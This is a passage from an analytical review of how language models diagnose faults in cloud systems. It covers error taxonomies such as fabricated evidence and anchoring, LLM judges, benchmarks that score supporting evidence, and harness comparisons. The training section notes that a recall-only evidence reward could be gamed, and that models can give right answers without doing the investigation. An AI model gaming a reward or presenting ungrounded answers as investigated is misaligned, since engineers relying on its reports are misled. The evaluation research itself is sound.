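> The cause is unknown. Uploads failed for all users of both consoles, but users could still create cases. The fault is probably in something both consoles use for uploads, such as the upload service or the route to it. It would help to check recent changes to the service and the route, and whether upload requests are reaching the service.

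This answer separates the information in the summary from the model's inferences, and the two checks would probably have led an engineer to the load balancer. But CloudIR-Bench would most likely have marked it incorrect.

Some systems are designed to give answers of this kind. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built one that keeps a running record of evidence, competing explanations, contradictions and next checks, and can leave a case unresolved. They tested it on 66 real incidents and scored the diagnostic process separately from the final answer. In *PACE-LM* (2023), a model first rates how strongly past incidents support a proposed cause, then gives its confidence in that cause. A later section covers how to grade the evidence behind a diagnosis.

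Training and grading also have to treat "cannot determine" as the right answer when the evidence doesn't establish a cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) takes such examples from real investigation reports and uses them to teach models when to close a case. Incident databases probably contain many similar examples, since Tran and colleagues discarded many reports because they gave no cause.

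## Sixteen reasoning errors in 48,000 fault diagnoses

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave models alerts from the failing system and a map of its components, far more information than the short summaries in CloudIR-Bench provide. The models still got most of the diagnoses wrong. In about half of the transcripts the researchers examined, the model cited at least one alert, measurement or log message that did not exist.

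### Alerts, a map and three ways of working

Riddell and colleagues used 152 cases from MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, two small cloud applications in which engineers had caused faults on purpose. MicroSS has 24 components, ten possible fault locations and five fault types, such as a missing file or a crashed process. Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, has 60 components, 56 possible fault locations and 15 fault types.

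The models did not read raw telemetry. Software first reduced it to three kinds of alert:

- A log alert was an error message or a rare type of message.
- A metric alert meant that a measurement, such as memory use, had moved more than three standard deviations from its average. The alert gave the direction as "up" or "down".
- A trace alert meant that one component's call to another was unusually slow or had returned an error.

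The researchers also built a map of each system by hand. It listed the services, the running copies of each service, the databases and the host machines. Links between them showed, for example, which service calls which and where each one runs.

Six freely downloadable models took part, with between 3 and 104 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They worked in three ways:

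- In a single pass, the model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered at once.
- In ReAct, it received the alerts and alternated between reasoning and calling a tool, such as one that lists a component's neighbours on the map.
- In Plan-and-Execute, it first wrote a plan, then carried out the steps with the same tools and revised the plan as it went.

Every answer had to contain three ranked hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type, a path from the fault to the alerts and a justification. The instructions included no option to give fewer than three or to answer that the alerts were insufficient.

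The DeepSeek model could not call tools, so it took only the single-pass test. That left 16 combinations of model and workflow. Testing each combination on 300 cases, with two layouts for the alerts and two for the map, produced 19,200 runs. The other 28,800 were presumably the runs in which the researchers withheld one type of alert. All 48,000 runs concern the same 300 cases in two systems, so the results are less general than a reader might assume from the total.

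### How often the models found the fault

A hypothesis counted as correct only if it had the right location and fault type. The table shows the best result on each system, both from the larger Qwen 3 model.

| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis correct | 31% | 3.5% |
| Any of the three correct | 36% | 9% |
| Any of three random guesses correct | 6% | 0.4% |

On MicroSS, a random guess has a one in ten chance of naming the right location and a one in five chance of naming the right type, so three guesses get both right about 6% of the time. The models did much better than chance, but an engineer could not have relied on them. On Online Boutique, the larger Qwen 3 included the right location in 24% of its ReAct runs and the right type in 25%, but it paired them correctly in only 9%.

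Tools made little difference to these scores. The larger Qwen 3 got 36% on MicroSS in a single pass, 35% with ReAct and 30% with Plan-and-Execute. Plan-and-Execute also doubled its average time per case to nearly 11 minutes. The two smallest models, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2, failed to complete 87% and 77% of their Plan-and-Execute runs, often because they reached the step limit.

Riddell and colleagues point out that some scores were worse than random guessing. The failed runs explain part of this, and the way the comparison works explains another part. Three different guesses from a list of five fault types include the right one 60% of the time, whereas the larger Qwen 3 scored only 51% on MicroSS in a single pass. But its first hypothesis had the right type 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from a single guess. The model probably proposed the same fault type at several locations,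 which is sensible but covers fewer types than three different guesses.

All six models are old now, but the study is still useful for the kinds of mistake it identified. A later section covers how newer models perform on similar tasks.

### The sixteen errors

To make their list of errors, the researchers read 30 transcripts, wrote provisional definitions and revised them over seven rounds with 20 new transcripts each. They sorted the errors into general reasoning mistakes, mistakes specific to root cause analysis, and procedural mistakes in the model's investigation. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a master's thesis on the same study, gives the percentage of transcripts that contained each error.

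| Group | Error | What the model does | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or measurement that is not in the data | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| General | Wrong time order | Names a cause that happened after its effect | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| General | Unsupported causal link | Claims that one event caused another without support from the alerts or the map | 84% | 73% | 60% |
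| General | Insufficient evidence | Cites real evidence that is too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| General | Anchoring | Settles early on one hypothesis and neglects others | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as generalising from one failed request | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes statements that cannot both be true | 15% | 15% | 28% |
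| Specific | Misread metric | Treats falling memory use as a memory leak, for example | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Specific | Confused source | Blames the component that reported a symptom | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Specific | Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service when the evidence does not single it out | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Specific | Arbitrary choice of evidence | Passes over the earliest or most frequent alerts without a reason | 28% | 36% | 34% |
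| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim that a later result contradicts | 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| Procedural | Imagined tool result | Assumes what a tool would return and treats it as fact | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Theorises at length instead of checking | 0.3% | 22% | 21% |
| Procedural | Stalled repetition | Repeats its plan or reasoning without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
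| Procedural | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a number that affects the diagnosis | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The percentages add up to about four errors per transcript. Fabricated evidence is the most surprising error, because every model had the full list of alerts in its instructions and could have copied a real one.

One invented alert in any of the three hypotheses was enough to mark the whole transcript. If the hypotheses were independent, the figures of 44% to 52% would mean that about one hypothesis in five contained fabricated evidence.

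The workflows are harder to compare than they appear in the table. Most procedural errors need several turns, so they could hardly occur in a single pass. The rules also allowed a transcript to be marked for anchoring only if the model had a chance to explore alternatives. Plan-and-Execute probably has lower figures for insufficient evidence and unsupported links partly because many of its runs failed, and a run that ends without a hypothesis has none to check for these errors.

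### One alert sequence and five ways to misread it

A short sequence of alerts in Riddell's thesis helps tell the errors apart. In the version below, letters replace the component names. A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D.

| Time | Type | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:44:40 | Trace | A's call to B is slow |
| 8:44:40 | Trace | B's call to C is slow |
| 8:44:40 | Trace | C's call to D is slow and returns a server error |
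| 8:44:42 | Log | C reports "D: Service refuse" |
| 8:44:48 | Metric | C's outgoing network traffic is up |

Most likely, D was refusing C's requests, and A and B were slow because they were waiting for C. The alerts do not show why D refused. Two of the five fault types in MicroSS, a crashed process and a wrong permission setting, could cause the refusals.

The following wrong answers are made up, but each matches one of the definitions.

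- **Fabricated evidence:** "D ran out of memory, as its memory alert shows." There is no memory alert.
- **Confused source:** "C is the root cause because it logged an error." C logged the error, but the message is about D.
- **Wrong time order:** "A burst of traffic from C overloaded D." The traffic alert came eight seconds after the call had already failed. The extra traffic may have been C trying again.
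- **Unsupported causal link:** "A database on D's host machine used up the disk." This would be unsupported if the map placed the database on another machine.
- **Anchoring:** The model decides at once that D crashed and never looks at its permissions or its host.

Many systems record metrics only every 15 or 30 seconds, so a real cause could show up eight seconds late. The researchers give a clearer example of wrong time order, in which a model blames a background save that started at 12:20 for memory and disk problems that began at 12:15.

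Fabricated evidence is probably the most dangerous of the five for an engineer. Anyone who compares the answer with the alerts it cites can see the confused source and the wrong time order. But an invented memory alert makes "D ran out of memory" look well supported, and the engineer will discover the problem only by searching for the alert.

### How GPT-5 judged the transcripts

The 19,200 transcripts were too many for people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5 mark the errors in 3,073 of them, about 100 for each combination of system, model and workflow. They chose GPT-5 partly because it was not being tested and so could not favour its own answers.

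GPT-5 followed a fixed procedure. For each piece of evidence in a hypothesis, it had to search the alerts up to three times for an exact or close match. If it found none, it marked the evidence as fabricated and skipped the other checks on that hypothesis. If it found a match, it compared times, checked causal links against the map and assessed whether the evidence was strong enough. It then checked the whole transcript for procedural errors. For every error, it had to quote the passage responsible.

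The table understates errors such as wrong time order because of the skipping rule. A hypothesis that cited one invented alert and also reversed the order of events counted only as fabricated evidence.

Two of the authors independently checked 30 of the judged transcripts. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is much higher than the agreement between experts on robot faults or haulage trucks in the previous section. Some of the difference may be because it is easier to decide whether an alert is on a list than whether a diagnosis is right.

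The 0.92 figure also warrants caution. The paper doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement between the two authors or between them and GPT-5, although the project's web page, the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, describes it as validation against human annotations. The authors had also helped write the definitions and were reviewing transcripts that GPT-5 had already marked. And 30 transcripts contain very few examples of the rarer errors. An imagined tool result, at a rate of 6% or 7%, would appear in about two of them.

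### Errors that went with wrong diagnoses

The researchers then compared how often a model was right in transcripts with and without each error. Four errors stood out: anchoring, stalled repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. When any of these was present, the model was right at least 15 percentage points less often, and the relative drop was at least 45%. For example, if 30% of transcripts without anchoring contained a correct hypothesis, at most 15% of those with anchoring would.

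These are associations, so the errors may not have caused all of the drop. The published comparisons are broken down by workflow but not by model. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more often than the Qwen models and were also less accurate, so anchoring could partly be a sign of a weak model. Stalled repetition can end a run before the model gives any answer, which automatically makes the run wrong.

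GPT-5 also appears to have seen the correct answers, since it was instructed not to mark an error merely because the model disagreed with them. A judge that knows the correct answer may be more lenient toward reasoning that reached it. Having GPT-5 rejudge a few hundred transcripts without the answers would show whether seeing them affected its judgments.

Transcripts in which a model confused the source or relied on insufficient evidence were correct more often than those without these errors. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that models give three hypotheses. Suppose a model correctly concludes from the sequence above, with good evidence, that D has crashed. It still has to give two more hypotheses, so it names C as the cause because C logged the error, and adds a vague problem with A's host. The transcript counts as correct because one hypothesis is right, but it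 also contains both errors because of the other two.

That explanation is good but probably incomplete. In two of the three workflows, 85% of transcripts were labeled as having insufficient evidence somewhere, so the remaining 15% are an unusual comparison group. Some of them presumably lack the label because the model fabricated its evidence or never gave an answer.

Excessive speculation and imagined tool results were even more strongly associated with correct answers in ReAct, where models that made these errors were right about one and a half times as often as those that did not. In Plan-and-Execute, the errors were associated with far fewer correct answers, mostly because the same runs broke down. The ReAct result may be due to Qwen 3 4B, which was one of the more accurate models even though it explored the map with tools in only 23% of its ReAct runs. Failing to explore was the sort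 of behaviour that counted as speculation, so the result does not show that speculation improves a diagnosis.

### The effect of removing logs, metrics or traces

In a further test, the researchers withheld one type of alert at a time.

| Alerts withheld | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy on location usually fell by 7 to 15 points |
| Logs | Accuracy on fault type fell by up to 13 points |
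| Traces | Accuracy on location and type together rose by up to 7 points |

The effect of logs makes sense because a message such as "Service refuse" describes the kind of problem in words, whereas metrics point to a particular component, such as a machine whose memory use has jumped.

The improvement without traces is more surprising, because traces record how a request moved between components and should make a fault's source much easier to find. Riddell and colleagues found that the trace alerts were numerous and noisy. The models also concentrated on which service called which and ignored other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on. About a third of the Online Boutique faults were on host machines, which a model will never reach if it only follows calls between services.

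In the sequence above, the three trace alerts add little to C's log message, which already names D. A real case could have dozens of such alerts. The thesis recommends giving models a summary, such as "latency bottleneck detected in webservice1", instead of every slow call. The result means only that a long list of slow calls was a poor way to present traces to these models, not that engineers should stop collecting them.

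### Gemini's "imaginary cause"

*Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?* (Palacin and Brown, 2025) is the best source on what it is like to work with a model that has fixed on the wrong explanation, which the percentages do not show. SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep online services running. Palacin and Brown work for ClickHouse, which sells a database for storing telemetry. They caused four faults in a demonstration web shop, gave several models access to the data and asked what was wrong. If a model failed, they gave it hints.

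One fault was in the recommendation service, which suggests products to customers. Its cache kept growing, so the service processed longer and longer product lists until it reached its processor limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro never found the fault, despite seven follow-up questions.

1. It first blamed some connections that had lasted ten minutes. They carry live updates of the shop's settings, so they are meant to stay open.
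2. Asked to look at the logs, it blamed the shop's front end, then a network delay of about 250 milliseconds on every call the front end made.
3. Asked about resource use, it found that the recommendation service had reached 100% of its processor limit.
4. Asked why, it suggested that the service might be processing a very long product list. This was right, but Gemini checked the length of the list in the product catalogue, found ten products and dropped the idea. OpenAI's o3 looked at the recommendation service itself and found that the number had jumped from 10 to over 20 million.
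5. Gemini then decided that there must be a "poison" product that set off some inefficient code. It searched for one, found nothing, and told the developers that this product was the root cause and that they should look for it.
6. Asked about resource use at the time of one particular failure, it saw a normal reading, abandoned the processor explanation and returned to the network delay. It called this its "Final Verified Conclusion".

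The poison product, which Palacin and Brown describe as an "imaginary cause", is a clear example of an invented cause. Gemini reached it by elimination. Since the list was short, it concluded that the fault had to be in one of the products. Elimination works only if the explanations ruled out are wrong, and Gemini had just ruled out the right one by looking in the wrong place.

The anchoring is clearest in the final step, where Gemini went back to its earlier theory because of one normal reading. It also kept returning to traces when Palacin and Brown asked it to use the logs, much as the models in the Waterloo study concentrated on calls between services.

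In another case, the payment service had a full cache. Gemini gave a disabled setting named "cartFailure" as the cause and recommended turning it on. That setting simulates a failure, so turning it on would have added a second fault.

Claude Sonnet 4 anchored less dramatically. It found 12 restarts of the recommendation service that Palacin and Brown had missed, and traced them to the processor limit. It identified the cache only after they asked why the processor was so busy. The need for hints is a more serious weakness than it may seem, because a hint like that is harder to give when you don't already know the answer.

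The four original models found the cause without hints in 5 of 16 attempts and with hints in 9 more. Gemini accounted for both complete failures. GPT-5, which came out as Palacin and Brown were finishing, did about as well as o3. The test is too small to rank the models, which are all out of date. ClickHouse also benefits from the conclusion that engineers need a fast database. The transcripts are still convincing, because anyone can follow Gemini's reasoning and see where it went wrong. In *AI SRE agents*, a ClickHouse page updated in July 2026, Brown reports much better results at one company but still recommends leaving decisions to people.

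Other researchers have found similar behaviour. In one case from *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an agent fixated on an advertising service that always produced noisy data. It never examined the underlying infrastructure, where a database component was the real cause. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) reports on 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent. In 57 cases, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it listed the true cause but ranked another one higher, and in 8 it found clear evidence of the true cause but left it out of the answer. Better data would not have helped much in the last two groups, 43 cases in all, because the agent already had the relevant evidence.

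### Proposed remedies

Riddell and colleagues suggest several remedies, none of which they tested:

- Make the model consider several different explanations early, to reduce anchoring.
- Have it criticise its own answer, or compare several answers to the same case.
- Check that the evidence is sufficient, that causes come before effects and that every causal link exists on the map.
- Give it explicit rules for choosing evidence, such as starting with the earliest and most frequent alerts, or train it on examples of good diagnosis.

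The checks on evidence look like the best place to start, because much of the work does not need a language model. If every alert had a number and the model had to cite it, a short program could reject any hypothesis that cited a missing alert. The same program could compare times and look up links on the map. LLMLog does a similar check by comparing the words a model has copied with the original log line. Fabricated evidence appeared in about half of the transcripts, so even this simple filter would catch a lot. It would miss the more common problem of citing a real alert that is too weak to support the hypothesis.

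Asking models for several explanations could lead them to pad their answers with weak ones, as the requirement for three hypotheses already seems to have done. It would be better for a model to consider several explanations while it investigates, then report only those the evidence supports, even if there are none.

More recent systems use some of these ideas. *Beyond Fault Localization* describes DiagGuard, which gives the agent an overview of the system before its first query, has it audit its own approach before it starts, and checks its reasoning before it answers. For the noisy advertising service, DiagGuard reached the database component. *Graph of States* (2026) lets the model add evidence to the diagnosis only by interacting with its surroundings, for example by running a query. According to the paper, this greatly reduced fabricated evidence. Many of the remaining failures came from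 a lack of specialist knowledge, which this restriction cannot supply.

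## Correct causes named without supporting evidence

Riddell and colleagues' grading could count a diagnosis as correct even when the model had cited an alert that did not exist. Most benchmarks grade similarly, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful investigation. Three benchmarks from 2026 score the evidence separately. In two of them, just under a fifth of the correct answers lacked the required evidence, and in the third, close to half of one model's correct answers did. Some of those answers were guesses, but others rested on evidence that the scoring rules did not count.

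### The usual culprit

Suppose expired database passwords cause 70% of checkout failures at a web shop. A model that always gives this diagnosis will be right 70% of the time without checking the logs. But when the cause is a full disk, the model will give the same diagnosis, and the engineer will renew a valid password while the shop stays down.

The cause the model named on Monday was correct, but the model had invented it and would have given the same answer whatever had happened. The diagnosis had therefore already failed on Monday. The engineer could rely on it only after doing the investigation that the model had skipped.

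A model that guesses a common cause without evidence would score well on a benchmark where most cases have that cause. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified test cases may have led researchers to overestimate how well diagnostic methods work. According to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), an answer key that lists only the faulty component cannot separate reasoning based on evidence from "keyword luck". That paper describes a competition with 400 faults in which agents also earned credit for the key evidence they covered.

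### The path from fault to symptom

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 test cases whose answer key contains the whole chain of effects from the fault to the symptom. Such a chain is hard to work out backward from the symptom. Because the faults were caused on purpose, the researchers knew where each chain began and could verify it forward, from cause to effect, using a procedure they call PAVE.

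A public collection of these cases, *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, contains telemetry from before and after each fault, the fault's location and settings, and the verified chain. One case is a processor overload in the search component of a hotel booking system. The recorded chain runs from that component through the search service and the website's front end, both of which raised alarms.

*Beyond Fault Localization*, by several of the same researchers, explains in more detail how they built similar chains for another set of cases. Every step in a chain needed a way for the fault to spread, such as one service calling another or two services sharing a machine. Each step also needed a sign in the telemetry that the fault had spread at that time, such as abnormal calls, a shift in a measurement or an error message.

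Fang and colleagues tested 11 leading models. On average, the models named exactly the right set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases and at least one right service in 76.0%. They connected a right service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5% of cases. So about 19% of the answers that named a right service (14.5 of the 76 percentage points) had no verified path.

The 76% is generous because an answer that lists several services counts as correct if any one of them is right. The drop from 76% to 20.7% is also much larger than the drop to 61.5%, so answers more often included extra services or missed some than gave an unsupported path. An engineer given a list of five suspected services would still have to do most of the diagnosis.

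Links between services are harder to identify than the services themselves. If a fault spreads from A to B to C, a model that reports A to C to B has named all three services but neither of the real links. *Beyond Fault Localization* reports that agents had more trouble with the links even when they had found the source.

### Checking what the agent retrieved

Even a correct path doesn't prove that the agent investigated. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, the agents wrote down the path at the end, and its links did not have to come from queries. A model could have guessed both the path and the cause from which services usually call each other.

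*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the data that the agent retrieved. The researchers caused 754 faults in two demonstration applications, Online Boutique and TrainTicket, which ran on Kubernetes, a system for running services across a group of machines. For each fault, they saved the responses to hundreds of possible queries. An agent chooses its own queries and receives the saved responses, so every agent investigates the same incident. It then names the faulty component and the fault type.

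Annotators listed the facts needed to establish each cause, an average of three facts per cause, and all the queries that would reveal each fact. The evidence is complete if the agent retrieved every required fact. If different sets of facts could establish a cause, one complete set is enough.

GPT-5, which is more than a year old, gave the right component and fault type in 68% of cases on each of two applications, Online Boutique and TrainTicket. Its evidence was incomplete for nearly half of those right answers on Online Boutique (33.1% of all cases) and 43% of them on TrainTicket (29.4% of all cases).

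A model can also retrieve all the required evidence and still give the wrong answer. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did this in 21.7% of the Online Boutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5. *Diviner* (2026) describes a tool for large-scale infrastructure that found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations its developers scored but averaged 80% for groundedness. It makes sense to report the two scores separately, because an engineer can continue from a well-supported investigation that has not reached the cause.

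### An investigation that scored zero

A Kubernetes service forwards requests to running copies of a program that carry a particular label. In one Online Boutique case, the agent found that the shipping service had no copies to forward requests to and that it forwarded only to copies labeled "shipping_service". The agent correctly reported that this label did not match the one on the copies, but it never looked at the copies' label, which was "shippingservice", without the underscore.

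| Fact | Retrieved |
|---|---|
| 1. The service has no copies to forward requests to | Yes |
| 2. The service looks for "shipping_service" | Yes |
| 3. The copies have the label "shippingservice" | No |
| 4. The application's configuration file shows both labels | No |

Complete evidence for this kind of fault requires fact 1 and either fact 4 or both facts 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues also calculate partial credit by averaging the required parts, using the better score where there are alternatives. Here fact 1 is present and the better alternative is half complete, so the partial score is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The complete-evidence score is zero because neither alternative is complete.

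The agent was mostly at fault. The underscore was a strong clue, because the service's own name has none. But a service also has nothing to forward to if no copies are running or none are ready, and the benchmark includes both kinds of fault. One more query would have confirmed the cause and shown the engineer the correct label to enter.

Still, 0.75 is a more accurate score than zero for an investigation that was one query short. The strict rule would also give zero to an agent that saw healthy copies running and deduced the mismatch without reading their label, even though that reasoning would be sound. Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that engineers should see the faulty setting itself before they change anything. That is good practice for a repair, but the agents had to submit only a component and a fault type, without an explanation.

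The agent was more clearly at fault in another case. The slowest tenth of responses from the product catalogue had gone from taking at least about two milliseconds to at least four seconds, and the agent blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the file. The code did contain a three-second pause, but a slow network or an inefficient loop, both among the possible answers, could also have slowed the responses.

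The researchers read 100 investigations by GPT-5 and two other models, all with the right answer but incomplete evidence, to see which kind of case was more common.

- In 73, the agent stopped at a telling log message or event without checking the setting or resource behind it.
- In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed.
- In 5, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the annotators had not listed.

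So most of these agents had a reason for their answer. If the same shares held for GPT-5 on Online Boutique, it guessed correctly in about 7% of all cases, not 33%. The 73 agents that stopped at a log message apparently recognized a familiar symptom and named a cause without checking further. An engineer would want to hear that suggestion only if the agent also said what it had not checked.

### Training on the evidence

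In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) apply the same idea to data pipelines, the chains of tables and calculations behind business reports. In their example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The wrong rates pass through the payments table and then the revenue table to the dashboard.

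The evidence path consists of the exchange rate, payments and revenue tables. Two agents name the exchange rate table. One has inspected the path, while the other has read only the dashboard figure and a log. The main evidence score is recall, the share of the path that the agent inspected:

evidence recall = items on the path that the agent inspected / all items on the path.

A correct answer counts as grounded if recall is at least 0.5. The first agent's recall is 1. The paper gives the second agent a recall of one-third, but neither thing it read is on the path, so the formula should give zero. Both values are below the threshold. The threshold is lenient, since an agent that opened the payments and revenue tables but not the faulty table would pass with a recall of two-thirds. A separate reasoning score measures how many of the expected steps the agent performed and justified.

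The main test has 64 tasks, which each model attempted twice. Seven commercial models found the cause 48% of the time on average. Typically, 18% of a model's right answers were ungrounded, meaning they lacked supporting evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 69% of its answers right and 59% both right and grounded.

All 75 ungrounded right answers came from tasks where something had visibly failed, such as a build or a test. In tasks where a number was wrong but no error appeared, as in the exchange rate example, all 105 right answers were grounded. This is probably because error messages can give away the answer. In an early test where someone had renamed a column, the error message named the missing column. GPT-5 found the cause every time, but 92% of its attempts counted as ungrounded. The paper calls such an answer a "lucky guess", which seems an unfair label when the model read the error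 message correctly.

Kwok and colleagues then used the evidence score to train Qwen3-30B, a freely downloadable model. The model made several attempts at each task, and training reinforced the better attempts in each group. A right answer received a higher reward if the model had inspected more of the evidence path. The table compares this method with two others that trained on attempts collected in advance. All three were tested on about 500 tasks kept out of training.

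| Training | Right answers | Grounded share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 83.7% |
| Imitating reference investigations | 17.1% | 47.9% |
| Tuning on earlier right answers | 22.7% | 53.5% |
| Reward for evidence during new attempts | 36.7% | 94.6% |

The evidence reward raised the share of tasks with a right and grounded answer from 24.4% to 34.7%. The two other methods made the model worse on both measures. Kwok and colleagues explain that the final answer looks the same whether or not an investigation supports it, so training on right answers can teach a model to skip the investigation as easily as to do it. The figures for the imitation method need some caution because the paper reports right answers in only 17.1% of tasks but ungrounded right answers in 20%, which cannot both be true.

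The comparison doesn't include a version that made new attempts and was rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence reward may therefore explain only part of the gain in accuracy. Its effect on grounding is more plausible, because it rewarded grounding directly.

The gains were also much smaller on the main test, where the researchers used a related method in which another program kept producing new faults aimed at the model's weaknesses. Qwen3-30B stayed at 3.9% correct, while the stronger Qwen3.6-27B rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, with almost no change in the grounded share.

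Rewarding the process is an older idea from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), models trained on labels for each step of a solution were significantly better at judging solutions than models trained on labels for the whole. But in that work the labels concerned whether each step was correct. Evidence recall concerns only whether the agent opened the right tables, so a model could raise its score by opening more of them and ignoring what they contain. A reward that also counts precision, the share of inspected items that are on the path, would make this less profitable. Kwok and colleagues use one to choose training examples:

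reward = *α* × (1 if the answer is right) + *β* × evidence F1 − *λ* × cost.

Evidence F1 combines recall with precision, and *α*, *β* and *λ* set how much each part counts.

### Whether the evidence affected the answer

An agent can retrieve the right data and still base its answer on something else. In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested for this in four trained log detectors, including LogRobust and NeuralLog, whose confidence Li and colleagues measured. The detectors give every log event an attention weight, and an engineer might take the highest-weighted event as the reason for an alarm.

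The first test checked whether the event that caused the anomaly received the highest weight. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, it did in only 13.7% of cases on average, and it was among the five highest-weighted events in 41.1%. Engineers therefore should not read the weights as a diagnosis. The alarms can still be right, because an event that reliably accompanies a fault is a good reason to raise an alarm even if it did not cause the fault.

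The second test is more useful here. The researchers removed the event with the highest weight and ran the detector again. If the detector had relied on that event, its confidence should have fallen. On average, the event supported the result in 61.3% of cases, and for NeuralLog in only 40.4%. (The paper once describes a rise in confidence as support, presumably by mistake, because the researchers train their own detector to lose confidence when the event is removed.) The paper gives no figure for removing an event at random. That might lower confidence about half the time, so 61.3% is weak evidence of reliance.

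The researchers' own detector, FaithLog, scored 34.1% on the first test and 82.7% on the second. Its training directly rewarded a drop in confidence after the removal, so the higher score on the second test is unsurprising. The first result is more informative, and it shows that FaithLog still gave the most weight to the wrong event about two-thirds of the time.

The same test would work on a language model. An engineer could delete the log line the model cited and ask again. If the model gives the same cause with the same confidence, it may not have relied on that line. But another line may also support that cause, in which case the model would be right to keep its answer.

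### Several good routes to the same cause

Each evidence score depends on a list of what counts as evidence, and an agent may have good evidence that is not on the list.

The objection applies most strongly to *DataTrace*, which accepts only one path per task. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from symptom to cause could fall below the threshold. Seven models attempted each of those tasks twice, and these 98 attempts could account for many of the 75 ungrounded answers.

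This objection is weaker against *Cloud-OpsBench*, whose annotators listed alternative facts and several ways to find each one. When the researchers checked 100 investigations, they found only five with a valid route missing from the list. With a sample of that size, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%, and the researchers were judging their own lists. Even so, missing routes can explain only a small part of GPT-5's incomplete investigations. The strict rule against deduction probably matters more.

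The path in *OpenRCA 2.0* describes how the fault actually spread, so a different path is less likely to be equally valid. But a fault can spread along several routes at once, and the hotel booking case has three recorded. An engineer may also not need the whole path. If the payment database's log contains "password expired" at the minute when checkouts began to fail, most engineers would renew the password before tracing the failure through every service in between.

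A fairer standard would be whether the evidence rules out the other likely causes, however the agent found it. A diagnosis based on the expired password message would pass, as would one from an agent that saw healthy copies of the shipping service running and deduced that the labels did not match. The agent that never checked whether any copies were running would still fail, as would the model that names the password as the cause every time.

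## Whether the model or the program around it causes the errors

An agent can't use evidence it never retrieves, and what it retrieves depends partly on its harness, the program that feeds the model data and carries out its actions. Some harnesses let the model choose its queries, while others make it follow a fixed procedure. With the same model, accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between harnesses, so some errors that look like poor reasoning come from the harness. The model matters too. The best current combinations of model and harness name the faulty component first in nearly nine out of ten test cases.

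### The same 90 failures for every method

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, built a benchmark called RCAtlas from eight public data sets of failures in online services. They screened 542 cases, dropped those with problems such as contradictory labels, incomplete data or no visible sign of the fault, and chose 90 of the remaining 348. Each method received telemetry from before and during the incident, along with a list of components, and returned a ranked list of suspects. A method scored if its first suspect was right, and a random ranking scored 5.5% of the time.

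The researchers tested three simple harnesses:

- In the one-call harness, a program collects the measurements, log templates and events that changed, and the model answers at once.
- In the SQL agent, the model writes its own database queries.
- In Codex, the model writes and runs its own analysis code.

The study compared simple harnesses with five published agents, whose designers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, and with seven older methods that use no language model. With three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses ranked the right cause first in 65–77% of cases, and the published agents did so in 16–53%. The older methods, most of them statistical, did so in 6–39%.

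| Harness | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 69% | – | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL agent | 69% | 71% | 79% | 84% | – |
| One call | 60% | 60% | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Flow-of-Action | 54% | 47% | 59% | – | – |
| RCAgent | 54% | 43% | 50% | – | – |
| RCA-Agent | 32% | 34% | 63% | – | – |
| DecompRCA | 24% | 29% | 32% | – | – |
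| mABC | 11% | 20% | – | – | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did equally well with Codex, although Astra ran at a higher reasoning setting. A sixth model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored between 58% and 74% with the simple harnesses, partly because it didn't finish every case.

The SQL agent and Codex beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points on every model that ran both kinds of harness. The one-call harness was also ahead each time, but its lead on GPT-6 Luna could be due to chance. Bi and colleagues rebuilt three of the five published agents from their papers because the code was not available, and the rebuilt versions may differ from the originals. The score also covers only the component, so some right answers may lack supporting evidence, as in the benchmarks of the previous section.

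### One log line that a fixed procedure missed

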